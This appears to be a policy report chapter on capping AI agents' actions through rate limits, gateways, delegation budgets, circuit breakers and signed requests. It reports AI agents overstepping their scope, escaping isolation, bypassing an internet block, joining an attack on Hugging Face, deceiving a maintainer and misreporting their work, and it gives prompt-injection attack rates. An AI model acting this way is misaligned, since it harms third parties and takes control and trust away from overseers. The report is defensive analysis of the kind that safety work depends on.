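Wikimedia's developers had figures showing that a limit of 5,000 requests an hour would have affected fewer than 0.1% of logged-in users, or about 20 people in a given hour. But those 20 were very active contributors doing important work with tools that make many requests. Stopping them could harm Wikipedia more than stopping 20 randomly chosen users.

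A shop with 200,000 customers a day would stop 200 of them at the same percentile, probably including many of the same people each day. One might be a carer who buys for her parents and an aunt from her own account. An accountant who files hundreds of tax forms each spring would also look abnormal, although each client has filed only once. Someone who controls a computer by voice may run out of time on a form and have to reload it repeatedly. A limit on running time would restrict her even more, because every step takes her longer.

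Some of these mistakes are easy to avoid. A tax office can count an accountant's filings per client, and a shop can slow down a heavy user before cutting her off. People also need a way to request a higher limit. Wikimedia's rate limits restricted the Wiki Education Dashboard, a tool that serves many users, and staff had to add an exception by hand, according to Wikimedia's *Wiki Education Dashboard being rate-limited for OAuth login and token fetching*.

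Exceptions work better if heavy users can get them in advance. About a third of requests to Wikimedia's APIs came from unidentified sources, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026). The Wikimedia Foundation decided to give higher limits to sources that identified themselves and to exempt approved bots. Wikimedia's table of limits, some of them provisional, allows unidentified visitors 500 requests an hour and authenticated ones 10,000. But a volunteer on the mailing list Wikitech-l (2026) complained that the required login was difficult to set up for people whose homemade bots do essential moderation.

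The developer and a critic also disagreed about when new users should get a higher limit. The developer suggested seven days and 1,000 edits. The critic thought 1,000 was far too many and wanted to start with an easy requirement, tightening it only if scrapers abused it. The developer replied that nobody checks requests the way other editors check edits, so the foundation notices excessive load only when something breaks. I think the critic's approach is better for a shop that can watch its traffic and respond within minutes. A public office that notices excessive submissions only after accepting thousands of forms has more reason to start with a strict requirement.

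A percentile limit also doesn't account for how much load the service can handle. If the typical customer loads 20 pages a day and the limit is 250, the load could rise more than twelvefold without any customer exceeding the limit. Few people shop that intensively every day, but agents could. And if the shop recalculates the percentile each year from traffic that includes agents, the "human" limit will rise with their activity.

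### Wikipedia's bot policy

Wikipedia has much more experience than most websites in deciding what software may do. Under its bot policy, an operator asks a committee to approve each task, and the committee usually requires a supervised trial. The bot edits from its own account, which must be recognisable as a bot's, and the operator has to repair any damage. By convention, a bot makes no more than 20 edits a minute without explicit approval. Unless the work is urgent, it should also edit slowly enough for people to review its changes.

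Those two speed rules can conflict, because 20 edits a minute is 28,800 a day. *Code of Conduct / Bots*, from the collaborative music database MusicBrainz, allows a bot only 1,000 edits a day so that users can check them all. At 20 seconds each, checking them would take one person about five and a half hours.

MusicBrainz also blocks any bot with more than 2,500 edits still open. If a bot's queue is full and people close 300 of its edits a day, it can add only 300 new ones a day. A public office could likewise tie the number of new filings to how fast its staff work, though honest people would then have to wait to file.

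Some evidence suggests that approval works. *Even Good Bots Fight* counted how often Wikipedia's bots undid each other's edits and concluded that they were often in conflict. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) later examined what such edits were for and found that most were routine or even collaborative. Its most striking example is Addbot, which removed 146,614 contributions by other bots in March 2013. Wikipedia had moved its links between languages to a central database, and Addbot was deleting the old copies. Its operator had explained the task in advance, and the committee had approved it within two days.

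A limit based only on deletions would have stopped this useful work. But Geiger and Halfaker had no comparable Wikipedia without a bot policy, so they can't show how much of the good behaviour was due to approval.

AI agents have made the policy harder to apply. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist wrote several Wikipedia articles without approval. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that the agent worked at a human pace and volume, which the existing rules weren't designed to catch, but the agent wrote that it had been "editing at scale", according to Gizmodo. Volunteers noticed it because its articles read like AI writing. The approval rule gave them grounds to block it, but only after they had found it.

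Later that month, Wikipedia's editors banned using language models to generate or rewrite articles, with some exceptions, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. They evidently thought lowering the speed limit would not be enough.

A service could approve a task once for all of a provider's agents, since approving every household's agent separately would be impractical. The rule about responsibility would transfer easily, because a shop could require each agent to name someone who will answer complaints.

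### Order-to-trade ratios

Some stock exchange customers have long placed far more orders than they complete. A trading firm's software may place thousands of orders and cancel nearly all of them within seconds. The exchange has to process every order, and other traders see offers that disappear before they can accept them.

EU rules therefore make exchanges limit the ratio of unexecuted orders to transactions. An exchange divides a member firm's orders by its completed trades and subtracts one. A firm that sends 5,000 orders and completes 50 trades has a ratio of 99. The exchange calculates the ratio by both number and volume, so a firm can't offset large cancelled orders with tiny trades.

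The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/566* (2016) requires the order-to-transaction ratio to be calculated separately for each financial instrument, such as a company's shares, to prevent excessive volatility in that instrument. The exchange sets the maximum ratio. Aquis' *Order to Transaction Ratios*, for example, prohibits the exchange's members from exceeding the published ratios.

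The rules needed clarification even though exchanges already record every order. *Order to Trade Ratio (OTR)* (2017), from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, explains what to do when a firm has completed no trades and the ratio's denominator is therefore zero. ESMA's *Order-counting methodology for bulk quotes* (2018) addresses how to count a bundle of quotes that may cover several instruments. Shops and public offices would have to settle similar questions about what counts as one request.

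The best evidence on such ratios comes from fees that exchanges introduced before the EU rules, and it suggests that a crude ratio can discourage useful activity along with the waste. *Order-to-Trade Ratios and Market Liquidity* (2015), by Sylvain Friederich and Richard Payne, found that traders offered to buy and sell much smaller quantities after a fee on high ratios began in Italy, which made large trades more expensive. *Throttling Hyperactive Robots* (2018), by Kjell Jørgensen, Johannes Skjeltorp and Bernt Arne Ødegaard, found that a fee in Oslo led traders to lower their ratios without the same damage. The Oslo exchange had exempted orders that helped other traders, which may explain the difference.

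For a shop, the equivalent would be a limit on page loads per order. This would catch the agent that loads 5,760 pages to buy one kettle, but it would also penalise a customer who compares products carefully and decides not to buy. The shop could reduce that problem by allowing everyone some page loads before the limit applies and calculating the ratio over several months. It should take into account the value of orders as well as their number, or an agent could improve its ratio by buying a 50-cent sponge.

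A ratio would be less useful to a public office. Staff have to read every completed filing, so an agent that completes everything it starts may cause the most work.

### The BOTS Act

The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, deals with people who use software to buy large numbers of tickets and resell them. It prohibits anyone from bypassing the technical controls that a ticket seller uses to enforce its published purchase limits or queue order, but it doesn't ban bots themselves. It also prohibits people who took part in the bypassing, or should have known about it, from reselling the tickets obtained that way. The act covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people.

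An agent that waits its turn and buys two tickets under a limit of six does not violate the act. The limit is on tickets per buyer, which is close to limiting the harm itself, because each ticket one person buys is unavailable to everyone else. A shop with 500 discounted kettles could likewise limit each customer to two, whether she orders them herself or through an agent.

Sellers usually apply limits per account, so a buyer can get around them by using several accounts. In August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued a broker called Key Investment Group, alleging that it had used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert where the limit was six. That is an average of 5.6 tickets per account, so every account could have stayed within the limit.

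There is little evidence that the act has reduced bulk buying. The FTC first enforced it in January 2021, more than four years after it became law, against three New York brokers. They agreed to judgments of $31 million but had to pay only $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest. A broker might reasonably have concluded that the risk was small. More enforcement could have made the act work better, but its record is a reason not to expect much from a published limit that nobody checks.

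### Ceilings across many agents

A website or a public office has no natural limit on its total, as a stadium does with its seats, so someone has to set one. There is a proposal from finance for how to write such a limit.

Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, would give an agent that serves a firm's customers two limits. If *v(a)* is the size of an action, such as the amount of a refund, the agent may take it without asking a person only if

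v(a) ≤ κ

and only if everything it has done within a recent period also stays below a larger limit:

sum of v(a) over the period ≤ K

A person must approve any action above the per-action limit κ. If the total across actions exceeds the limit K, the agent must stop acting alone until someone has reviewed it.

A bank might set κ, the limit on each payment, at $100 and K, each agent's daily limit, at $5,000. If an agent misread the refund policy and kept paying out $90, every payment would be below κ, but K would stop the agent after 55 payments. Five agents with the same fault could pay out $24,750 before all of them stopped. Aldridge and Krawciw therefore want firms to monitor the total across agents that share a model supplier. With a joint limit of $10,000, the five agents could make only 111 payments in total.

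This approach adds up the consequences of actions instead of counting the actions. Aldridge and Krawciw would have each institution assign a severity score to acts that involve no money. A household agent's provider could use such a scale to make one insurance cancellation count for more than a day of routine emails. But it isn't obvious how many annoying emails would be as bad as one uninsured house, so irreversible acts probably still need their own limit.

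The proposal is designed for a single institution that controls its own agents, and nobody has tested it. The paper includes a simulation in which the chance of two trading agents losing money at the same time rises from 39.2% to 79.3% in a crisis. Aldridge and Krawciw chose the settings to produce those figures, so the simulation illustrates the danger but doesn't show how likely it is.

A stronger theoretical reason to count agents that share a model as one group comes from *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj, 2026), which argues that a shared model creates a risk that doesn't shrink as the number of agents grows. In the earlier example of agents that misread a rule about basements 1% of the time, the share of wrong forms has a standard deviation of about 3.1 percentage points if the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.1. This is true for both 20,000 agents and two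 million, so a provider can't make its service more predictable by running more copies of the same agent.

Agents may also act together without sharing a model. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) treats dependence on the same suppliers separately from how much agents react to the same signals on similar timescales. Shopping agents built on different models could all rush to one website when it announces a sale. The website's own ceiling would catch that surge, which a ceiling for each model would miss.

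A provider of household agents could cap the filings that all its agents send to one office each day and queue the rest. But if five providers each set the same cap, the office could still receive five times as many filings as one cap allows. A company that supplies a model to all five could set a broader cap, although it may not know which of their requests lead to a filing. The office can see the total it receives, so it is best placed to decide how many filings it can handle.

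### Sharing out a ceiling

Once there is a limit, someone has to decide whose agents can act within it. If a shop can serve agents 500,000 page loads a day and handles requests in order of arrival, agents that start at midnight may use up the day's page loads before other customers wake up.

The shop could instead divide the pages among providers. In this example, three providers have a total of 100,000 users, and each user's agent wants ten pages. Last year Provider A made 95% of the requests and Provider B made 5%. Provider C is new.

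| How the shop divides 500,000 pages | A's 80,000 users get | B's 15,000 users get | C's 5,000 users get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally between providers, with unused pages going to A | 3.75 each | 10 each | 10 each |
| By last year's requests | 5.94 each | 1.67 each | None |
| Equally between users | 5 each | 5 each | 5 each |

Equal shares for providers would encourage a large company to split itself into several small ones. Shares based on past use would reward whoever made the most requests before the limit began, and would keep new companies out. An auction would avoid both problems but favour providers whose customers can pay more.

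Dividing the pages equally between users seems fairest, but it would give providers a reason to count people who signed up once and never came back. A household with three agents could also get three shares. The shop could reduce the first problem by counting only users who had bought something in the past year, though this would disadvantage new customers.

Equal shares also don't reflect what the pages are used for. The shop could reserve some of the 500,000 pages for checkouts, so that agents comparing prices couldn't prevent another agent from completing an order.

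## How can an operator hold an agent to its limits?

A shop can limit page loads on its own website, but the homeowner's limits have to apply wherever her agent goes. The easiest way to set them is to write them into the agent's instructions: spend no more than $50, take no more than 100 actions a day, ask before filing anything. A good model will follow these instructions nearly all the time, but the instructions alone can't block an action that breaks them.

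### Instructions and enforced limits

The model bases its next step on both its instructions and the web pages it reads, so hostile text on a page can lead it to exceed a $50 limit, as it could with the traveller's flight budget. The model may also lose count of its actions during a long task, or treat a $52 kettle as close enough to the limit.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites a public competition in which all 13 leading models followed planted instructions in some attacks, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even at the lowest rate, an agent that read 200 pages with planted instructions would have a 63% chance of following at least one, if the attempts were independent.

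An operator can enforce a limit in separate software, so that it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. For example, a program outside the model can hold the card, keep a running total and refuse any payment that would take the total above $50, whatever the model writes. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, states the principle as "the model is not a security boundary". The paper concerns agents that manage a company's servers, and its design assumes that an attacker already controls the agent. It reports no measurements of how well the design works, but the assumption is sensible because people need a limit most when the model has gone wrong.

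Like a payment mandate, separate software can enforce only limits that can be written as rules, so the homeowner still needs to give the agent instructions for matters of judgment.

The limit also fails if the agent has another way to pay. An agent that works in the homeowner's own browser, where she has saved her card, could bypass the program. Podala Narasimha proposes keeping passwords and keys away from the agent and blocking nearly all its network connections, so that it can act only through a checkpoint. A provider can do this fairly easily on its own machines, but it is much harder in a browser that the homeowner also uses.

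### One purchase through a gateway

The checkpoint is called a *gateway*, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. Muruaga's version would handle the purchase of a $30 kettle roughly like this:

1. The model writes a request to pay a particular shop $30. No money moves, because the gateway has the card.
2. The gateway confirms which agent sent the request, and for which user and task.
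3. It checks the scope. Buying must be a permitted action, the shop must be a permitted shop, and the purchase must fit the task the homeowner set. The gateway also looks for dangerous combinations with earlier actions, such as reading her private messages and then sending something to a stranger.
4. It checks the budget. If the agent has spent nothing so far, $30 fits within $50.
5. It scores the act for irreversibility, possible damage and sensitivity of the data. Above a set score, the homeowner has to approve. Her approval covers only that exact request, so the agent can't get approval for a $30 kettle and use it on a $48 one.
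6. It writes a record of the decision, and refuses the request if it can't.
7. It sends the payment and returns the result to the model.

The request has to pass every check, and missing information counts as a failure. *Concordat* (2026), a programming tool for agents, separates approval from the model in a similar way. The model can request a step that needs a human decision, but only the application's approval function can authorize it.

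These checks resemble the conditions of a delegation envelope, except that the gateway applies them and the agent doesn't judge its own case.

### Circuit breakers

A budget blocks only the actions that would exceed it, while a *circuit breaker* stops the agent's whole run. It might trip after ten failed attempts at the same form, or when the agent spends in five minutes what it usually spends in a day.

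*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 reports of agents that overran their budgets, across 21 software frameworks. Retries that cost a few cents each can add up to thousands of dollars before anyone notices. The reports come from public complaints, so they can't show how common the problem is.

Khan points out that a breaker that monitors spending trips only after the agent has made the expensive request. The software can avoid this by reserving the likely maximum cost beforehand and releasing whatever the agent doesn't use. But the estimates have to be cautious, and Khan's default method reserves four to six times the actual cost. An agent with 50 cents left might be unable to make a 12-cent request because the software would have to reserve 60 cents for it.

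A breaker shouldn't wait for a person either. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got round a block on internet access during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 900 actions in that time.

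Stopping the agent suddenly also has risks, such as leaving the homeowner without internet between two contracts. The breaker should at least notify her of what the agent left unfinished, and only a person should be able to restart the run.

### The delegation budget

Limits are harder to keep when the agent hands part of its work to other agents. Muruaga's *delegation budget* is a set of six upper limits that pass from each agent to the agents it delegates to.

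| Ceiling | How the homeowner might use it |
|---|---|
| Delegation depth | Her agent may start a helper, but the helper may not start another |
| Cumulative blast radius (the total damage the agent could do) | A few calendar changes, or one email to a stranger |
| Irreversible effects | One purchase that she can't return |
| Sensitivity of data | House prices, but not medical letters |
| Combining different domains | No use of her tax records while shopping |
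| Computing cost | $2 for the whole task |

The gateway's software records the ceilings when the task begins and signs the record. The agent doesn't have the signing key, so it can't raise a ceiling without invalidating the signature. The running totals are also outside the model, so the agent can't change them by underreporting what it has done.

Scope narrows at each step of the chain. Muruaga describes a scope by four sets: the resources an agent may use (*R*), the types of action it may take (*A*), the classes of data it may handle (*D*) and the combinations of actions it may not make (*X*). When an agent with scope S₁ starts a helper whose role has scope S₂, the helper gets

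S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The symbol ∩ means everything that is in both sets, and ∪ means everything that is in either. If the homeowner's agent may read property sites and buy from shops, and the helper's role is to read property sites and court records, the helper may read only property sites. The helper must also obey both lists of prohibited combinations.

Muruaga measures blast radius by giving each resource a score from 0 to 1. A calendar entry scores 0.14 and sending an outside email scores 0.78. With a ceiling of 1, the main agent could send one such email but not two. By default, each helper's ceiling is 70% of its parent's, so the main agent's helpers would have a ceiling of 0.7 and couldn't send any. The scores are a matter of judgment, and an operator who rated emails at 0.3 would let the main agent send three.

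### How well the gateway worked

Muruaga tested the system on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in office work, banking, travel and workplace chat. In each of 609 pairings of a task with an attack, the test imitated a model that an attacker had taken over by inserting the attacker's chosen action after the agent's first legitimate one.

| Attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
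|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as altering a scheduled payment | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The protection made the agent less useful. Across 949 pairs, the share of users' tasks it completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve requests, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused everything that needed approval.

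In a second test, InjecAgent, the results depended heavily on the rules. The gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% of them succeeded when Muruaga removed one prohibited combination from the list. Even with the full list, 60.4% of attacks meant to do direct harm succeeded, because each needed only one permitted action. The mistake with the homeowner's stovetop kettle also needed only one permitted action, although no attacker was involved.

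Muruaga wrote separate rules for each domain and corrected faulty ones before the final runs, so an operator facing unfamiliar attacks should expect worse results. All the tests were simulations. The gateway also loses its record of earlier actions when a new session starts, so an agent could read a private document in one session and send its contents out in the next.

### Five helpers and 100 actions

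Suppose the homeowner allows 100 actions and her agent starts five helpers. If each helper inherits the limit of 100, the five can take 500 actions in total without any one of them exceeding it. If the agent instead divides the 100 actions among them, their total can't exceed 100.

Muruaga's rule allows the first case. It limits each helper to whatever remains of its parent's ceilings. If the main agent has taken ten actions, each of the five helpers has 90 left, and the total can still reach 460. The six ceilings don't include a plain count of actions, but the same problem affects irreversible acts. With a ceiling of two, five helpers could make ten purchases that the homeowner can't return. A gateway could prevent this by keeping one total for all the agents, but the rule as written compares each helper only with its parent.

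*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) uses a rule that closes the gap. An agent's budget must cover its own use plus all the budgets it hands out:

own use + sum of helpers' budgets ≤ agent's budget

A helper with no helpers of its own can't use more than its budget, so its parent's total can't exceed the parent's budget. The same reasoning applies up to the homeowner's 100, however many layers there are.

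Somebody still has to choose the shares. *Agent Contracts* (2026) suggests larger shares for harder jobs, or equal shares if nobody knows how hard each job is. It also suggests keeping 10% to 15% in reserve. With ten actions in reserve, each of the five helpers would get 18. A helper that needed only eight would return the other ten to a shared pool.

Programmers have made several kinds of mistakes when dividing a budget between an agent and its helpers. *Concordat* subtracts a helper's allowance from the parent agent's, but an early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with 100 actions could give a helper minus 50 and end up with 150.

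Timing causes another error. If the five helpers share an allowance of 100 actions and have used 99, all five may check at the same moment, see one action left and take it, for a total of 104. When Khan tested this kind of mistake with money, helpers that ran in parallel without proper accounting went over budget in all 30 trials, while three versions with proper accounting never did. One fix is to check the allowance and subtract from it in a single step, so no other helper can act in between.

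Refunds can also go wrong. If a helper stops responding, the main agent may assume it has failed and give its 18 actions to a replacement. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) warns that the first helper may only have been slow. If it then finishes its work, the total can reach 118. It is safer to hold back the 18 actions until the main agent knows what happened to them.

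### Do agents stay within their scope?

Several incidents in 2026 suggest that agents don't reliably keep to what people have authorised, at least under pressure, so enforcement matters more than it otherwise would.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise, in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

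The same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during another cybersecurity test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated anyway, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους* reports that many agents explicitly recognised that the attack was outside their test, and nearly all of those still joined in. A clearer statement of the test's scope might not have stopped them.

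Neither incident shows how often agents would fail at household errands. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and sometimes set up the task so that the agent wrongly believed no solution was possible within the rules. But some of AISI's agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to succeed. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents had received impossible tasks, and OpenAI believes, from tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack.

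Ordinary errands can be impossible too. The homeowner may ask for a refund that the shop has already refused, or for a kettle that has sold out everywhere. The stakes are far lower, but the agent again has to choose between reporting failure and looking for a way around the problem. Even a small failure rate would matter at scale. If 10 million people each sent an agent on one errand a day, and agents exceeded the scope of one errand in 10,000, there would be 1,000 incidents a day.

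OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more relevant to everyday use, because the company had intended the model for ChatGPT and its programming agent, Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Mint reports that the model was also less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Users want an agent that keeps trying, so other companies will probably face the same choice.

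There is also some evidence of improvement. OpenAI built a test, informed by the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. The gain was smaller on more ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have learned more about avoiding the kind of failure OpenAI had just seen than about respecting limits in general. Both results come from OpenAI, which sells these models.

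### Who gains when an agent does more?

The provider usually builds and runs the gateway, so the homeowner relies on the provider to restrain her agent. A provider that charges by usage earns less when the gateway restrains the agent.

A provider that makes a tenth of a cent on each action would earn 10 cents a day from a household limited to 100 daily actions. If five helpers each inherited that limit and used all of it, the provider would earn 50 cents. Across a million households, the mistake would bring in an extra $400,000 a day. Even an honest provider could give fixing it a low priority. Customers who noticed the extra 40 cents on their bills would complain, but many wouldn't notice it.

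The customer may not be able to check the bill either. Khan's budgeting software, like other tools of its kind, relies on the provider's report of the agent's usage. Some models also do hidden reasoning, which the provider charges for but the usual cap on output doesn't limit.

A flat monthly fee reverses the incentive, because each extra action costs the provider money. But the provider would still have little reason to limit tax appeals, which cost almost nothing to produce.

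### Making a provider's limits credible

Road transport has a similar problem, because haulage firms can earn more when their drivers work longer. EU law therefore limits driving hours and requires most heavy lorries to carry a tachograph, a sealed recorder that inspectors can read at the roadside. It also bans paying drivers by distance or speed of delivery if that encourages them to break the limits. Some firms tamper with the recorders, but inspectors still have more to check than the firm's word.

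For agents, the equivalent of the recorder would be a log that the provider can't secretly edit. In Muruaga's design, each entry includes a code calculated from the entry before it, so changing or removing an old entry breaks the sequence. Someone could still delete the most recent entries without a trace, unless the provider regularly sends the latest code to an outside body.

A log records only what went through the gateway, so auditors would also need to try to bypass it. If they made 300 varied attempts and all failed, they could be about 95% confident that similar attempts succeed less than 1% of the time. They should also test several agents at once, since a system that limits one agent to 100 actions can still allow five agents to take 500 in total.

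Auditors also need enough access to find out why a limit failed. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises, and say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted. This access was useful, but they were investigating after an attack, on terms the company had to accept. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether training caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

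The law could require providers to keep such a log, admit auditors they haven't chosen and report serious breaches within a few days. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took weeks to report. The law could also make providers refund any purchase beyond the user's recorded limit and forbid them to charge for actions beyond it, so that they would lose money when their gateways failed.

Such a duty would hold providers to the limits they and their users had set, but it wouldn't ensure that those limits were low enough for anyone else. A provider that had chosen a limit of 500 appeals a day could send that many to one county and still pass every audit.

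## How can a website or public office enforce limits on agents it does not run?

The county could set its own limit on appeals from that provider's agents, but it would first have to identify those appeals. It sees only the requests that reach its server, and if an agent works in the homeowner's own browser at her pace, its requests may look the same as hers.

Agents that run on their provider's computers cause a different problem, because thousands of customers may reach a site through one company. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks and unwanted traffic, argues that the site's operator can then see the agent but not the person behind it, and bears the losses from a disputed purchase or an abused password. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that the company also sells tools to address this, so it has a reason to emphasise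 the problem.

### How well can a service detect agents?

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven agents with 56 students as they booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a test website. A classifier trained on how visitors typed, scrolled and moved the mouse distinguished agents from people with almost no mistakes, but Cloudflare's bot detection detected only one of the seven agents.

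Between January and May, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues sent six agents to sites with common defences, such as CAPTCHAs and proof-of-work puzzles (*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, 2026). Some agents got past every defence, but the researchers could distinguish all six from humans by combining details of their connections and browsers. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested four classifiers that sort visitors into humans and bots. Three accepted between 30% and 39.1% of AI agents as human.

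Detection can work very well when researchers have studied the particular agents, but it works much less well with the general tools that most sites use. The good results may not last. Wang and colleagues tested their classifier on the same agents and website it had learned from, and they acknowledge that future agents may behave more like people.

Even an accurate detector would wrongly flag many people. Suppose a shop gets a million visits a day, 20,000 of them from agents. A detector that catches 99% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people would flag 19,800 agents and 9,800 people. If the shop blocked them all, about one in three blocked visitors would be human. People who dictate text or use screen readers may be especially likely to be mistaken for agents, but a study of 56 undergraduates can't show how often that would happen.

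Detection also can't identify the user. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that simple scripts can pose as AI agents by using the same browsing tools. Even if the county recognises an AI agent, it doesn't know whether the homeowner sent it or whether she has already appealed. A detector is therefore better for deciding when to ask a visitor for more evidence than for deciding whom to turn away.

### Three ways for agents and services to cooperate

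If agents are willing to follow a service's rules or identify themselves, the service doesn't have to guess. The tools for this differ in how much the service learns from them and in how many companies have to adopt them.

| Tool | What it contains | Who has to adopt it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission file | The site's rules for agents | The site and the makers of agent software | A proposal with working software, which agents follow voluntarily |
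| Signed requests | Proof of which service sent a request | The agent's provider and the site, or a company that protects the site | A draft standard; several large companies sign some of their requests |
| Delegation credential | The agent, its user and what she has authorised | The agent's provider, the site and whoever verifies the user's identity | Research designs and early work on industry standards |

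### Permission files

Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose a file called agent-permissions.json, which a site would publish at a fixed address. The idea comes from robots.txt, but the new file covers what an agent does on a page as well as which pages it visits. It has four parts:

- basic information, such as the version and date
- rules for particular parts of a page, such as a button or a form
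- guidelines in ordinary language
- links to any interface that the site has built for software.

The county could write a rule that lets agents submit its appeal form once a year if a person confirms the submission. A guideline could ask each agent to state that it helped prepare the appeal.

The software that controls an agent's browser can apply the rule by blocking clicks on the button, but whether the agent follows the guideline depends on the model's judgment. A hostile site could also use its guidelines to manipulate agents, so Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the file as untrusted.

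No agent has to obey the file. In *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web’s Rules of Engagement*, Srinivasan (2026) notes that robots.txt doesn't create a binding contract either, and Fayolle and colleagues cite earlier studies in which web agents often ignored it. Marro and colleagues have released software that reads the new file for agents, and they hope that popular agent tools will check it by default. Such a check would help with agents that would follow a site's rules if they knew them.

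But an agent can count only its own submissions, so the file can't limit the county's total.

### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth is a method for an agent to sign its requests, so a site doesn't have to trust the label a browser sends. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out how it works. For the homeowner's appeal, the steps would be:

1. The agent's provider creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes a matching public key at a web address it controls.
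2. The agent signs its request to the county with the private key. It includes the address of the public key and the time at which the signature expires.
3. The county's server fetches the public key and checks that it matches the signature.
4. If it does, the county can apply whatever limit it has set for that address, such as 500 appeals a day.

A valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major say it doesn't show that the agent is harmless or that anyone authorised the request, and their method doesn't identify users. The basic signature covers the site's address but not the contents of a form, so a county that accepts signed appeals from agents should require them to sign the contents too.

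Per-provider limits are also crude. A limit of 500 appeals a day is generous to a provider with 1,000 customers in the county and strict for one with 50,000. If the county blocks a provider because of one abusive customer, the provider's other customers lose their agents too. Rijo reports that Cloudflare has introduced a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. But someone who uses three providers would probably have three IDs.

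The standard is unfinished and could still change. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on it in early 2026, and the group's draft dates from September. Another IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let providers publish an agent's purpose and expected request rate.

Adoption is also partial, so for now a missing signature is weak evidence that an agent is dishonest. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google signs only some of its agents' requests and advises sites to keep relying mainly on older checks, such as network addresses. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Muse began signing requests around 12 October without announcement, but few of its requests carry a signature yet.

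### Delegation credentials

A signed request does not identify the user or list what she has authorised. South and colleagues propose adding this information with three digital tokens, based on the technology that lets people log in to one service with an account from another.

- The *user token* comes from a company or public body that has checked the homeowner's identity.
- The *agent token* identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
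- The *delegation token*, which the homeowner signs, links the other two. It states what the agent may do and when its authority ends, and can tell the county where to check whether she has revoked it.

Her delegation token might authorise this agent to file one appeal for one address by the end of the month. The county could verify all three tokens and refuse a second appeal, whatever the agent's instructions were.

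*Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a prototype website built on a similar principle. Users choose which data each agent may see, and the website rejects requests for anything else. In the paper's example, a highly trusted agent can work for two hours before it must prove its identity again, while the least trusted agent has five minutes. The prototype shows that a site can enforce a user's limits, but shops would still need a reason to pay for such a system.

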